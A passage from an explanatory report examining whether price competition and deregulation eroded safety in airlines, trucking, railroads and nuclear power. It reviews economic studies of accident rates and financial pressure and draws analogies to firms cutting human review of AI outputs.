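Some AI buyers can judge what they are buying better than airline passengers can. A bank that buys thousands of outputs a month can check a sample and will quickly notice a 2% error rate. Rose makes a similar point about aircraft, whose direct buyers are airlines with expert staff. But a sample is unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in a million outputs, so buyers also need to know how the developer tested its system. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many leading AI developers reveal too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to verify their claims, and that this secrecy also makes it hard to establish who is liable.

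Courts can make carelessness more expensive by holding companies liable for their AI's mistakes. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its chatbot gave him wrong advice about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The ruling makes the deployer pay, as Tsoy assumes, but the award would cover only a few hundred reviews at $2 each. If few victims of such errors sue, paying the occasional award can be cheaper for a deployer than checking.

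Few people would sue over a single rejected job application, but a group lawsuit can combine thousands of claims, which together could cost more than reviewing the rejections would have. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let a lawsuit against Workday, which sells software that employers use to screen applicants, proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. They allege that the software discriminated against them because of their age. The case also tests whether a company that supplies AI to others is liable for the AI's errors.

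An insurer can give a firm a reason to keep human review by tying the firm's premium to the quality of that review, but some insurers have chosen to avoid the risk instead. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional general liability clauses for 2026 that exclude claims arising from generative AI. A firm whose policy includes such a clause has to pay for its AI's errors itself, which gives it more reason to keep reviewers if it has enough assets to lose.

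Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI performs worse than it did in Armilla's initial assessment. An insurer with this kind of policy has a reason to measure how often the AI errs, which many customers can't do. But a firm may find it cheaper to meet the insurer's target error rate with a better model than with human reviewers. Insurance can even encourage a firm to cut human review if the premium doesn't depend on how carefully the firm checks its AI, because the insurer pays for the errors while the firm keeps the savings.

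### Hunt's study of AI in aviation

In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Berkeley, 2020), Will Hunt drew on industry interviews to examine whether competition was pushing aviation companies to adopt AI before it was safe. According to Gupta's *Research summary* (2020), Hunt found little evidence that competitive pressure would override safety, and some sign of a gentle "race to the top". Although many airlines had very thin profit margins, the industry was using AI for tasks such as predicting maintenance needs and planning routes, and had not given it control of flights.

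Aviation companies invested in testing without being told to, shared information about their mistakes and discouraged one another from competing on safety. When Airbus ran an advertisement implying its planes were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it. But regulators also demanded very high safety standards, certification was slow, and companies were reluctant to sell AI for critical tasks until the rules were settled. Hunt's findings therefore can't show what market forces would have achieved alone.

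Gupta's summary presents the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX planes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, as a warning of how severely the market punishes failure. In September 2020, a month after Hunt's report, a committee of the US House of Representatives published its finding that pressure to compete with a new Airbus model had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots turned out to need simulator training, which gave it a strong reason to argue that they didn't.

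The grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing about $20 billion, hundreds of times the losses in the older airline studies. Yet in January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US aviation accidents, concluded in 2025 that Boeing had not given its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also faulted the FAA for not ensuring that Boeing fixed repeated problems.

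## The case that safety rules and financial health decide the outcome

Investigators blamed both Boeing and the FAA for the 2024 Boeing accident, which fits a third view of price competition. On this view, competition creates hazards, but whether safety falls depends on how well the government enforces safety rules, whether firms can afford to follow them, and how fast the industry changes.

Savage (2003), a transport economist at Northwestern University, reviewed a generation of competition among American airlines, truckers and railroads and found that many early fears had come true. Inexperienced firms and "fly-by-night" operators entered the market, and some failing companies offered poor service in their last months. Yet crash rates fell by half in all three industries, and Savage concluded that stronger government oversight can prevent a decline in safety. Bier, Joosten and colleagues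 (2001) reached a similar conclusion in *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which wanted to know what might happen when nuclear plants had to compete on price.

### Protections that nobody had written down

The Civil Aeronautics Board limited entry to the airline business for economic reasons, but this also kept out risky firms. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start scheduled domestic service and granted none. It also kept existing airlines in business by giving troubled ones first claim on profitable routes and helping them merge. The market therefore had few firms that planned to leave quickly or had nothing left to lose, and such firms have the weakest reasons to pay for safeguards.

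Airlines with secure profits could also afford to do more than the law required. According to Bier and colleagues, many set limits on working hours and rules on stocks of spare parts that were stricter than the FAA's. Union contracts added further limits. Suppose the law lets a pilot fly 100 hours a month, but an airline stops at 80. The legal limit makes no difference to this airline while the government fixes fares. Once a cheaper rival schedules its pilots for 100 hours, the airline has a reason to do the same, and its passengers' safety then depends on whether 100 is a sensible limit.

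This is why Savage argues that explicit safety rules had to replace implicit ones. In trucking, the implicit protections included limits on entry and the unions at many established firms. Unions tend to make work safer because they also represent older, more cautious employees. After 1980 many small firms with worse safety records entered the industry, and Congress passed three laws in four years to tighten standards for trucks and drivers.

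Economic regulation had made railroads less safe. The government forced them to keep running lines that lost money and prevented them from offering the discounts they needed to compete with trucks. Railroads saved money by neglecting their track, and derailments rose. After Congress relaxed these controls, mainly in 1980, profits recovered and annual capital spending on track rose nearly fivefold. Price competition can therefore improve safety if the old rules were ruining the firms.

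But safety regulators had also become stricter, and in the 1990s they and the railroads still disagreed about who deserved the credit. The railroads said they had repaired the track because they finally had the money. The regulators replied that the money had only helped railroads respond to government pressure. Savage points out that spending and inspections rose together for more than a decade, which makes their effects hard to separate.

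Governments have never controlled prices or entry in commercial AI, but AI can still remove an unwritten protection. When an insurer needed an employee to process a claim, a person had to look at it whether or not the law required it. Once software can do the work, a government that wants a person to read each claim has to require it. It also has to check that the person actually reads the claim, because a doctor can sign off on one in 1.2 seconds.

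### Why a rule needs inspectors and solvent firms

A safety rule can stop working when more firms enter the market, even if the rule itself stays the same. Suppose a safeguard costs each firm $200,000 a year, the fine for skipping it is $600,000, and inspectors can visit 50 firms a year. With 100 firms, a firm that skips the safeguard faces a 50% chance of a visit and an expected fine of $300,000, so complying is cheaper. If another 200 firms enter and the number of inspectors stays the same, the chance of a visit drops to one in six and the expected fine to $100,000, so skipping the safeguard becomes cheaper than complying.

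A firm that is nearly bankrupt may skip a safeguard even if it is certain to be caught. If it has only $150,000 left, it can lose no more than that, which is less than the safeguard costs. The regulator therefore has to find the firm and stop it from operating. When many companies are failing, inspectors have more work and fines are less useful.

Savage found that the government had to do more monitoring and enforcement in all three transport industries, partly because there were more firms and they entered and left the market more often. But the FAA lost about a fifth of its inspectors in the years after deregulation. Bier and colleagues quote the economists Leon Moses and Ian Savage, who judged in 1990 that if weak oversight had caused more accidents, Congress and the Department of Transportation would have deserved much of the blame for adopting contradictory policies.

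### The study for the nuclear regulator

Bier's team studied American aviation, American railroads and British nuclear power. For each industry, they reviewed published research and then interviewed people who had worked in it. Meiller (2001) reports in *Prof studies nuclear safety in deregulated landscape* that they reviewed more than 250 documents. They interviewed five aviation veterans and ten people from the railroads, including managers, union members and a federal safety official. In Britain, they interviewed staff of the main private nuclear company and its regulator, and read the regulator's safety audits.

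The team did no statistical analysis of its own and was asked to concentrate on possible harm, so the study is better evidence of how competition can damage safety than of how often it does. Among the people interviewed, most railroad managers thought deregulation had paid for safer track, while most union members denied that safety had improved.

The most detailed findings on staff cuts come from Britain. The government privatized its more modern nuclear plants in 1996 as British Energy, and three months later the company's two operating subsidiaries began large job cuts, expecting to have less work. At the English subsidiary, most of the expected drop in workload never came, but the employees left anyway. The company hired contractors to fill the gaps, including some of the people who had just left, and the remaining staff had to supervise them on top of their own jobs.

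When the regulator audited British Energy in 1999, it found that some areas of nuclear expertise depended on one person and that some employees were working long hours that the company had not recorded. The regulator judged staffing at the English subsidiary "just sufficient" and told both subsidiaries to stop cutting staff until they could show that their forecasts were reliable. It also began to require every British nuclear plant to analyze the safety effects of major staff cuts before making them. British Energy replied that many employees had already arranged to leave by the time the extra work appeared, and that staffing at the power stations had hardly changed.

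Over the same period the company took better care of its equipment. An unplanned shutdown cost more in a competitive market, so managers told staff to finish repairs properly even if that delayed restarting the reactor. Bier and colleagues conclude that competition is most compatible with safety where safety also protects revenue. This gives a company more reason to maintain its pumps, which can stop sales the same day they break, than to keep experts whose absence costs nothing until someone needs their advice.

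British Energy also complicates the claim about financial health. The company was highly profitable, with help from government subsidies, but it still cut its expert staff too far, and it took an inspection to expose the mistake. In aviation and rail, unprofitable firms tended to have worse safety records, but according to Meiller, Bier warned that the cause is unclear. Lack of money may lead to accidents, accidents may drain a firm's money, or bad management may cause both.

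Mergers caused a different kind of trouble, because employees had to follow unfamiliar procedures. After USAir absorbed two other airlines in the late 1980s, its pilots deviated from rules or instructions about twice as often, and the rate fell only gradually over five years. In the 1990s the Union Pacific railroad bought a rival, Southern Pacific, and had three fatal accidents within seven months. Federal investigators, who had seen no warning signs beforehand, blamed understaffing, fatigue, thin supervision and poor dispatching. Mergers may still improve safety in the long run, since a larger company can afford its own training center and specialists.

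The study also found problems with safety culture, the shared habits that determine whether employees report dangers. Railroad union officials said that managers whose bonuses depended on low injury counts pressed workers not to report injuries. A safety official at one large railroad admitted that this happened and said the company had fired two senior officials for it. At Dounreay, a British nuclear site that the government had put on a commercial footing, the operator rewarded the people with the fewest reported incidents. Such incentives can make an industry look safer in official figures while it becomes more dangerous.

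### The danger of changing quickly

Bier and colleagues warn mainly about the transition to competition. Rapid layoffs and mergers can leave people unsure who is responsible for what, and managers have to learn new jobs while supervising dangerous work. The transition can also last a long time. Airlines and railroads were still adjusting more than 20 years after deregulation.

A company that cuts too many staff may not find out for years. Suppose it has a serious accident once every ten years on average, and a round of layoffs doubles the risk. It still has a 37% chance of having no accident in the next five years. By then it may have made further cuts, and the people who knew how to do the work may have found other jobs. The British regulator asked for an analysis before the cuts because it feared that companies would struggle to rebuild lost expertise.

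A company that replaces human reviewers with AI faces the same problem if serious errors are rare. It could keep some reviewers for a trial period and compare their findings with the AI's. But a company that changes its AI model every few months may never keep one model long enough to make the comparison.

### What would count against this view

A theory in which the outcome depends on enforcement, finances and the speed of change can explain almost any result. Its supporters can credit good inspectors or healthy firms if safety improves, and blame weak inspectors, struggling firms or sudden change if it gets worse.

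The airlines show how serious this objection is. After 1978 the FAA had fewer inspectors, dozens of airlines went bankrupt and the industry changed rapidly. All three were reasons to expect more accidents, yet accident rates kept falling. Bier and colleagues suggest that airlines may have had safety to spare, better technology may have hidden the damage, the damage may have come late, or pilots may have taken extra care. Each explanation is plausible, but with so many available, it is hard to see what airline record would have counted against the theory.

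The theory becomes testable if its supporters commit to predictions in advance. A test could compare two groups of similar firms that face the same price competition, one inspected often and one rarely. If both groups dropped the same safeguards at the same rate, that would count against the claim about enforcement. The comparison would have to account for the fact that regulators often send inspectors where they already suspect trouble, which can make inspection look harmful.

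The claim that financial health affects safety would look weak if firms had no more accidents or near misses in loss-making years than in profitable ones. The warning about cutting staff quickly would be wrong if companies that cut a quarter of their staff in six months had no more trouble than companies that took five years to do it.

Evidence could also favor one of the rival views. If financially healthy firms kept abandoning required safeguards despite strict enforcement, that would suggest competition matters more than rules or financial health. If struggling firms stayed safe for years under a weak regulator, and new technology didn't explain it, that would suggest market forces do more to keep firms safe. The early years of airline deregulation come close to this second case, but technology was also improving.

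### Where the three views disagree

The three views give different answers to five questions.

| Question | Competition removes safeguards | Market forces protect safeguards | Rules and finances decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did safety fall when price competition came? | Yes, or it improved less than it would have | No | Only where enforcement was weak, firms were failing or change was too fast |
| Does pressure on a single firm raise its risk? | Yes | Not much, while the firm has a reputation to lose | Yes, especially near bankruptcy |
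| Do firms cut human safeguards more readily than mechanical ones? | Yes, because wages never stop and careful checking is hard to prove | Only when people prevent too little loss for their cost | Yes, unless rules also cover staffing |
| Is this happening in AI now? | Yes, wherever customers can't see the checks | Mainly where checks no longer pay for themselves | Yes, where no enforced rule requires the checks |
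| Did rules, rather than markets or technology, keep safeguards in place? | Yes, where anything did | No, firms had their own reasons to keep them | Yes, when regulators enforced them and firms could afford them |

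## Accident rates before and after deregulation

By the usual measures, none of the four industries became more dangerous after price competition began. This rules out the simplest version of the first view, in which competition leaves the public less safe than before. Safety might still have improved faster without competition, and the evidence on that is much less clear.

### Airlines and their long-run trend

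About 110 passengers a year died in American airline crashes in the early 1950s. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) found that the number was about the same in the mid-1990s, although passengers were flying almost 35 times as many miles. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1990) found that accidents per departure were 36% lower in 1979–87 than in 1970–78. The rate would probably have fallen without deregulation, because flying had been getting safer for decades. Economists therefore ask whether the decline slowed after deregulation, rather than just comparing averages.

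Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, fitted this equation to accidents between 1955 and 1986:

ln(accident rate) = *B*₀ + *B*₁ × year + *B*₂ × deregulation.

The logarithm turns a steady percentage decline into a straight line. The deregulation variable is 0 until 1977 and 1 from 1978, so *B*₂ measures how far the accident rate shifted from that line after deregulation. Accidents per departure fell by 6.4% a year, which halves them every 11 years. After 1978 the rate was slightly below the line, but by too little to rule out chance. With data up to 1990, Rose again found no significant break, though the rate was slightly above the trend in the last four years. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler found no break in a similar test of passenger deaths per mile. Savage repeated both tests with data up to 1996 and reached the same conclusion.

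Savage then tried a different test, fitting a trend to the years 1960–78 alone and extending it to 1996. Deaths per passenger mile followed the extended trend until the mid-1990s, when five crashes in three years killed almost everyone on board. Accidents per departure leveled off instead, and by 1996 they were well above the trend.

The tests can disagree because they use the years after 1978 differently. Rose's equation measures whether those years were off the trend line on average, so good years in the early 1980s can offset worse ones later. The later years also help determine the line's slope, which makes a slowdown look smaller. Savage extends a trend based only on the years up to 1978. This sets a demanding standard, because accidents per departure had been falling by roughly 7% a year in the 1960s and 1970s. At that pace, the rate would have dropped to just over a quarter of its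 1978 level by 1996.

Rose also extended the accident-rate trend from the regulated years past deregulation, and found that actual rates were mostly at or below it. But the trend began in 1955, and accident rates barely fell in the 1950s, so it predicted a slower decline than a trend with a later start would have. The comparison also stopped in 1985, too early for actual rates to have moved far from the trend.

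Deaths per mile kept falling partly because journeys got longer. The average journey lengthened by 20% between 1978 and the mid-1990s. Most of the risk comes at takeoff and landing, so a flight that is 20% longer has about a sixth less risk per mile. Crashes had also become easier to survive. The average accident killed 80% of the passengers on board in the 1950s and less than 40% in the 1990s. When Savage returned to the question in 2003, he used the rate of fatal accidents per departure, which doesn't depend on journey length. That rate had stayed close to the 1960–78 trend except around 1989 and 1990, which suggests that the leveling off was mainly in nonfatal accidents.

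Savage attributes the plateau to stalled safety technology. The large improvements of the 1960s came with jet aircraft and better air traffic control. In 1996 airlines still relied on the Boeing 727 and the DC-9, and air traffic control technology had not changed since 1980. Blaming deregulation for the plateau would mean arguing that it held technology back, which Savage considers a stretch. Airlines would probably have kept the old jets anyway, because the jets were so successful and falling fuel prices weakened the case for replacing them. The government was responsible for modernizing air traffic control.

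This argument is plausible but unproven, because nobody can check what regulated airlines would have bought. But it shows why the 1960–78 trend is a poor forecast, since extending the trend means assuming that inventions as important as the jet would keep arriving.

Commuter airlines got new technology and became much safer. In 1975, flying a mile on a commuter airline was perhaps six times as dangerous as flying a mile on a large one. As traffic grew, commuter airlines replaced small piston-engine planes with larger turboprops, which rose from 23% of their fleet in 1978 to 72% in 1994. Deregulation helped create that traffic, but the government also tightened the safety rules for commuter airlines in 1978.

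### Accidents that airlines could have prevented

If airlines had cut corners, accidents caused by equipment failure or pilot error should have increased relative to those caused by factors such as bad weather. Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn sorted accidents by the event that started them. According to Rose, they found that accidents per departure fell by 54% between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71%, and those that began with a pilot's error fell at least as much as accidents overall.

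A 1993 doctoral thesis at Portland State University tested whether deregulation had shifted airline accidents and incidents from their trend, counting only those with causes under the airlines' control. It found a statistically significant but small harmful effect, and concluded that there was no need to regulate the industry again.

Both findings could be correct. Oster and Zorn compared averages, while the thesis used a falling trend as its baseline. If equipment failures were already declining quickly, they could drop by more than half and still be more common than the trend predicted. The thesis also included incidents, which Rose warns airlines report less consistently than accidents.

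### Savage's estimate of the extra deaths

Savage also tried to count the deaths that deregulation caused, by adding up three changes that it brought about.

| Change | Calculation | Extra deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| New airlines | 145,000 flights × 17.7 deaths per million flights × 50% higher accident rate | 1.3 |
| Airlines recently in bankruptcy | 960,000 flights × 17.7 deaths per million flights × 14.8% higher accident rate | 2.5 |
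| Commuter aircraft in place of jets | 8.5 to 20 million passengers × the difference in risk | 5.2 to 8 |
| Total | | 9 to 12 |

The switch from jets to commuter aircraft accounts for most of the total. In 1980–84 a commuter passenger's risk of death was 1.15 per million boardings, compared with 0.17 for a jet passenger, adjusted for the jets' extra stops. For 8.5 million passengers a year, that difference means about eight extra deaths a year. By 1990–96 the risks were 0.62 and 0.27, which would mean three extra deaths a year for the same number of passengers. Savage gets the lower figure by assuming that the number of affected passengers stayed at 8.5 million, and the higher one by assuming that it grew with the market and reached 20 million in the 1990s.

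Savage calls some of these estimates crude. The figure for bankrupt airlines relies on a link between profits and accidents that Rose estimated mostly from data before 1978. The figure for new airlines is based on the assumption that deaths rise in proportion to accidents, but a single crash can kill far more people than the yearly average. In 1996 a jet flown by ValuJet, one of these new airlines, crashed near Miami and killed all 110 people on board, about as many as would die in 85 years at the estimated rate of 1.3 a year.

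The total also leaves out any harm from crowded airports or inadequate inspection, and any benefit to passengers whose commuter airline bought better planes because its traffic grew. Even so, the total helps explain why the trend tests found no change. Nine to 12 deaths is roughly a tenth of the annual toll in the mid-1990s, and a change of that size is easy to miss when one crash can kill more than a hundred people.

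Savage compares these deaths with a much larger number of lives saved on the roads. He and Lance Bylow estimated that deregulation cut air fares by 8.6% after inflation and increased the number of flights by 6.7%, which reduced driving by 2.2%. After allowing for the higher death rate on rural roads and the fact that typical airline passengers are safer drivers than average, they concluded that deregulation prevented 200 to 300 road deaths a year between 1978 and 1988.

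In another study, Richard McKenzie and John Warner put the number at about 1,700 lives a year. Rose doubts this, because it would mean that former drivers accounted for most of the growth in air travel. Moses and Savage add that the oil price shocks of the 1970s may have changed how much people drove. But even a fifth of McKenzie and Warner's estimate would be over 300 lives a year, more than the number of passengers who died on American airlines in any year of the 1980s.

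AI could have similar side effects. If human review doubled the price of an AI medical service, some patients might go without advice, and a count of the AI's errors would not include the harm to them.

The lives saved on the roads are a good argument for deregulation as a whole, but they don't show that airlines were right to drop any particular safeguard. Savage values a life at up to $4 million, so the extra aviation deaths cost at most $48 million a year, against about $22 billion in annual benefits from deregulation. At the same value, the 2.5 deaths a year he attributes to financially stressed airlines cost $10 million. If those airlines could have prevented these deaths by spending $5 million a year on better maintenance, dropping that maintenance was erosion, however much passengers saved on fares.

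### Trucks and trains

The number of fatal crashes involving large trucks stayed roughly constant after Congress deregulated trucking in 1980, while the miles that trucks drove doubled, so the rate per mile fell by about half. Much of the improvement had nothing to do with trucking companies. More drivers wore seat belts, fewer drove drunk, cars protected their occupants better and emergency medicine improved. Savage allows for this by comparing trucks with all vehicles, and finds that the fatal crash rate fell faster for trucks than for vehicles overall.

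Comparing trucks with cars is more informative than looking at the trend for trucks alone, because they share the same roads. But trucking companies aren't responsible for all of the difference. The new trucking safety laws came in during the same years, and many people who die in truck crashes are in the other vehicle, so safer cars also lower the trucks' fatality rate.

The rate of railroad collisions and derailments per train mile peaked in 1978 and had fallen to a quarter of that level by the early 2000s. By then, the death rate among railroad employees was half its 1973 level. Comparing these rates with a simple extension of the trend before deregulation would exaggerate deregulation's benefits, because safety had been getting worse since the mid-1960s.

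Some of the decline came from railroads running more trains as single units from origin to destination, which reduced the work of sorting cars in yards, where most collisions and derailments happen. Yard work fell from 30% of train miles in the mid-1970s to about 11%. If yard work caused 65% of accidents at the start, this change alone would have cut the overall rate by about a third. The actual drop was three quarters, so most of it needs another explanation. The main candidates are the new investment in track and the stricter inspections described earlier.

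Deregulation also moved some freight from railroads to trucks, which are more dangerous. Savage cites an estimate by Kenneth Boyer that this shift caused 30 to 230 extra deaths a year. Cheaper transport can therefore increase or reduce deaths, depending on what customers used before.

### The sale of American nuclear reactors

Nuclear power offers a better test, because only part of the industry entered the competitive market. Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete on price, while the rest stayed with utilities whose prices the government still controlled.

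*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) used difference-in-differences to compare the reactors that utilities sold with the ones they kept. Suppose emergency shutdowns fell from ten a year to five at the sold reactors, and from ten to seven at the others. Only the extra drop of two would count as an effect of the sale. This removes the effect of anything that changed for every reactor at the same time, such as better technology or a new national rule. The airline studies had no such comparison group, because deregulation applied to every large airline.

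Hausman found that safety improved at the reactors that changed hands. They had fewer unplanned power changes caused by malfunctions, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The improvement is still notable because these reactors were also running more, which gave them more chances to malfunction. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked deregulation and mergers to a 10-percentage-point rise in reactors' operating efficiency, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*.

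A later study makes the improvement look less certain. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reexamined unplanned emergency shutdowns and corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods. The effect of the sales became much smaller and less significant, and it was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to the issues they raised.

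A benefit that depends on two particular years is weak evidence of a lasting change. The effect could be strongest in later years because better management takes time to show results, but most of the sales had happened by 2002. Lei and Tsai's result isn't evidence that competition made reactors more dangerous either. On the available measures, safety at the competitive reactors held steady or improved.

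This may not apply to other countries. In *Unbundling the Atom*, Benson (2019) studied reactors around the world and found that opening electricity markets had widely varying effects on their reliability, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. Reliability is central to Hausman's explanation of why competition might have helped, though it is not the same as safety.

### Why an outage is a motive for safety

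A nuclear reactor is expensive to build and cheap to run, so its owner wants to run it as much as possible. For example, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour loses $36 million in sales during a 30-day shutdown and saves little except fuel. Its owner would gladly spend $5 million on maintenance to prevent that shutdown. Utilities with regulated prices had less reason to prevent shutdowns, because the government let them charge customers enough to cover their costs.

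Hausman suggests that this is why competitive owners improved both output and safety. British Energy's more careful repairs after privatization fit this explanation.

Many firms that use AI lack this motive. A serious malfunction can stop a reactor from earning money, but an insurer's AI keeps working after it wrongly refuses a claim. Good maintenance also gives a reactor more hours to sell electricity, whereas human review slows an AI's output.

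Some uses of AI are more like the reactor, in that a failure immediately stops the owner's income. If an AI agent running an online shop deletes the price list, for example, the shop can't sell anything, so the owner has a strong reason to pay someone to prevent that. But the same owner has less reason to prevent errors that overcharge customers without anyone noticing.

Hausman stresses that the reactor owner's motive also requires a strong regulator with the power to close unsafe plants, and that the results might not hold if safety rules weakened. She also warns that an owner about to close a plant permanently might skip repairs. An AI company that caused its own outage would have a similar incentive to fix the problem, but few AI deployers face a regulator that can shut down their system because its errors hurt other people.

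### What before-and-after comparisons miss

The number of accidents limits what any of these tests can detect. In the mid-1980s large American airlines had between 15 and 25 accidents a year. With 200 accidents expected in a decade, chance would typically move the total by about 14, so a 20% increase, or 40 accidents, would probably stand out. About one accident in five was fatal. With 40 fatal accidents expected in a decade, chance would typically move the total by about six, so a 10% increase, or four accidents, would be too small to detect.

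The equations use a variable that switches from 0 to 1 in 1978, which treats airline deregulation as a single event, but the government phased it in between 1978 and 1983. Those years also included a recession and the air traffic controllers' strike, so even a clear break in the trend would not prove that competition caused it.

Moses and Savage also point out that the comparison mixes the effects of competition with those of poor government oversight. Suppose that accidents fell from 100 to 64 after deregulation, but would have fallen to 60 if the government had hired enough inspectors and air traffic controllers for the larger industry. From the record, we would see the drop of 36 but not that better oversight would have prevented four more accidents. If accidents had risen instead, we could not tell from the record alone whether to blame the airlines or the government.

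Accident counts can also look good while safety gets worse. Moses and Savage cite evidence that airline pilots had become less experienced on average, as airlines hired quickly to meet demand. Reported near collisions in the air were 41% more common per departure in 1987 than in 1980, although these reports are voluntary and can rise when the subject is in the news. But studies of injuries to airline workers and of the industry's insurance premiums found no sign that deregulation had made flying more dangerous.

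Damage may also come late. Savage suggests that a failing airline could still benefit from careful maintenance and training from better years. He also thinks the United States was "lucky" that no airline about to leave the market had a major fatal crash in the early 1980s.

The risk of rare disasters is the hardest to judge, so Hausman has to assume that reactors with fewer small malfunctions are also less likely to have a catastrophe. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) casts some doubt on this assumption. It found that safety improvements after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 made nuclear incidents rarer but did not significantly change the distribution of losses from the largest ones, so an incident that did occur was about as likely as before to become a disaster. Similarly, an AI company that reports fewer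 everyday errors may have done little to limit the damage from its worst ones.

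## Whether airlines under financial and competitive pressure had more accidents

A national accident rate can stay flat while a few struggling airlines become more dangerous. If the airlines that operate a tenth of all flights had 30% more accidents, the national rate would rise by only 3%, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Economists have therefore also studied whether individual airlines with low profits or little experience had more accidents. Most of these studies link low profits to somewhat more accidents, mainly at smaller airlines. The evidence on competition itself comes from a few studies and is much weaker.

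### Profits and the next year's accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986, and most later studies build on the results. Rose measured financial health by operating margin, which is operating profit, before interest and tax, as a share of revenue. An airline that takes in $100 million and spends $95 million on operations has a margin of 5%.

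Accidents can themselves reduce profits, so Rose compares each year's accidents with the previous year's margin. The lag also gives spending cuts time to affect safety.

The average airline in the study had only 1.3 accidents a year. Rose therefore uses a Poisson model, which describes counts of rare, independent events. In this model, an airline's expected number of accidents in a year is

departures × *e*^(*b* × last year's margin + other factors).

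The other factors include the average length of the airline's flights, its past flying experience and its share of international flights. They also include whether the airline was Alaskan, because Alaskan airlines had about three and a half times as many accidents per flight as comparable airlines elsewhere. A separate term for each year accounts for industry-wide changes.

The estimate of *b* is −0.969, with a standard error of 0.537. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, therefore goes with 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. If profits made no difference, chance would produce an estimate this far from zero about 7% of the time, so this result alone is only suggestive.

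The link between low profits and accidents becomes stronger when Rose compares each airline with itself, which helps rule out bad management as the cause of both. Suppose one airline has an 8% profit margin and one accident every year, while another of the same size has a 2% margin and two accidents. Comparing them would suggest that profits matter, but neither airline's record shows what happens when its margin changes, because neither margin does.

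The second method excludes permanent differences between airlines, such as consistently good or bad management, by comparing each airline only with itself over time. Airlines had more accidents after their own financially bad years, and the estimated effect was larger and more precise than the main estimate. A change of management could still explain this result if the new managers lost money first and had accidents later.

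### Small carriers and large ones

Rose also divided the airlines by size. The 15 small ones had fewer than 75,000 departures a year, and the six large ones, such as American, Delta and United, had more than 225,000. The table shows what the estimates imply if an airline's margin falls by 10 percentage points, for instance from 5% to −5%.

| Airlines | Coefficient (standard error) | Change in accidents | 95% range |
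|---|---|---|---|
| All, main estimate | −0.969 (0.537) | +10% | −1% to +22% |
| Small, each compared with itself | −2.777 (0.943) | +32% | +10% to +59% |
| Medium, each compared with itself | −1.803 (0.637) | +20% | +6% to +36% |
| Large, each compared with itself | −0.685 (0.580) | +7% | −4% to +20% |

The 10% and 32% figures come from different methods, so airline size doesn't account for the whole gap between them. The main estimate's method gives an increase of about 26% for small carriers and zero for large ones, but the small carriers' figure is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The ranges in the table also overlap, and Rose could not rule out that profits matter equally at airlines of every size.

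Even a 32% increase in the accident rate would be too small to notice at a single small airline. An airline with 50,000 departures a year and the average accident rate would have an accident about every six years. If its margin fell by 10 points and stayed low, it would have one about every four and a half years.

Incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident, are almost 30 times as common, so they allow a more precise test. Rose examined them at 26 airlines between 1981 and 1986. Each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents at small carriers and 2–3% fewer at medium ones. At large carriers, higher profits were associated with slightly more reported incidents. This time the difference between the size groups was far too large to attribute to chance.

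Reporting habits may explain the reversed sign. Airlines report many incidents themselves, and a large airline with money to spare might record hazards more thoroughly. International flights offer other evidence that reporting distorts these data, since they had about 35% more accidents than domestic flights but almost no reported incidents. The distortion probably doesn't explain the result for small carriers, though. If struggling airlines concealed incidents, the link between low profits and incidents would look weaker than it was.

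Rose suggests two reasons why large carriers might react less to financial pressure. The FAA may watch them more closely, partly because an airline's true accident rate becomes clear sooner when it has many flights. Large carriers may also find it easier to raise money in a bad year. A small carrier has more freedom to decide what to spend on safety, and may have to cut that spending when its revenue falls.

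### Whether lack of money is the cause

Devra Golbe had earlier looked for the same link in data from before deregulation. She found no statistically significant relationship, though in her estimate more profitable airlines had more accidents. Rose attributes such results to small samples. When she split her 30 years of data into shorter periods, the uncertainty of the estimate doubled, although low profits were still associated with more accidents in each period.

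Another problem, according to Savage, is that about three quarters of Rose's data come from before deregulation. In the 1960s and 1970s, richer airlines may have been quicker to buy new, safer jets. If so, money improved safety, but that would be weak evidence about whether airlines cut corners on safety in a price war.

Later data partly answer this objection by showing that the result doesn't depend on the years when airlines were replacing their first jets. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, studied 1980 to 2002 and again found more accidents at less profitable airlines. According to Savage, the pattern by size was also similar, with a link that was statistically significant for 18 regional airlines, though only at the 10% level, and not significant for 12 major ones.

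By contrast, a Canadian study by Georges Dionne and colleagues examined 120 airlines between 1976 and 1987, and Savage reports that smaller airlines with higher margins had more accidents. But airlines whose debts exceeded their assets had worse safety records than the rest, and small airlines that spent more on maintenance had better ones.

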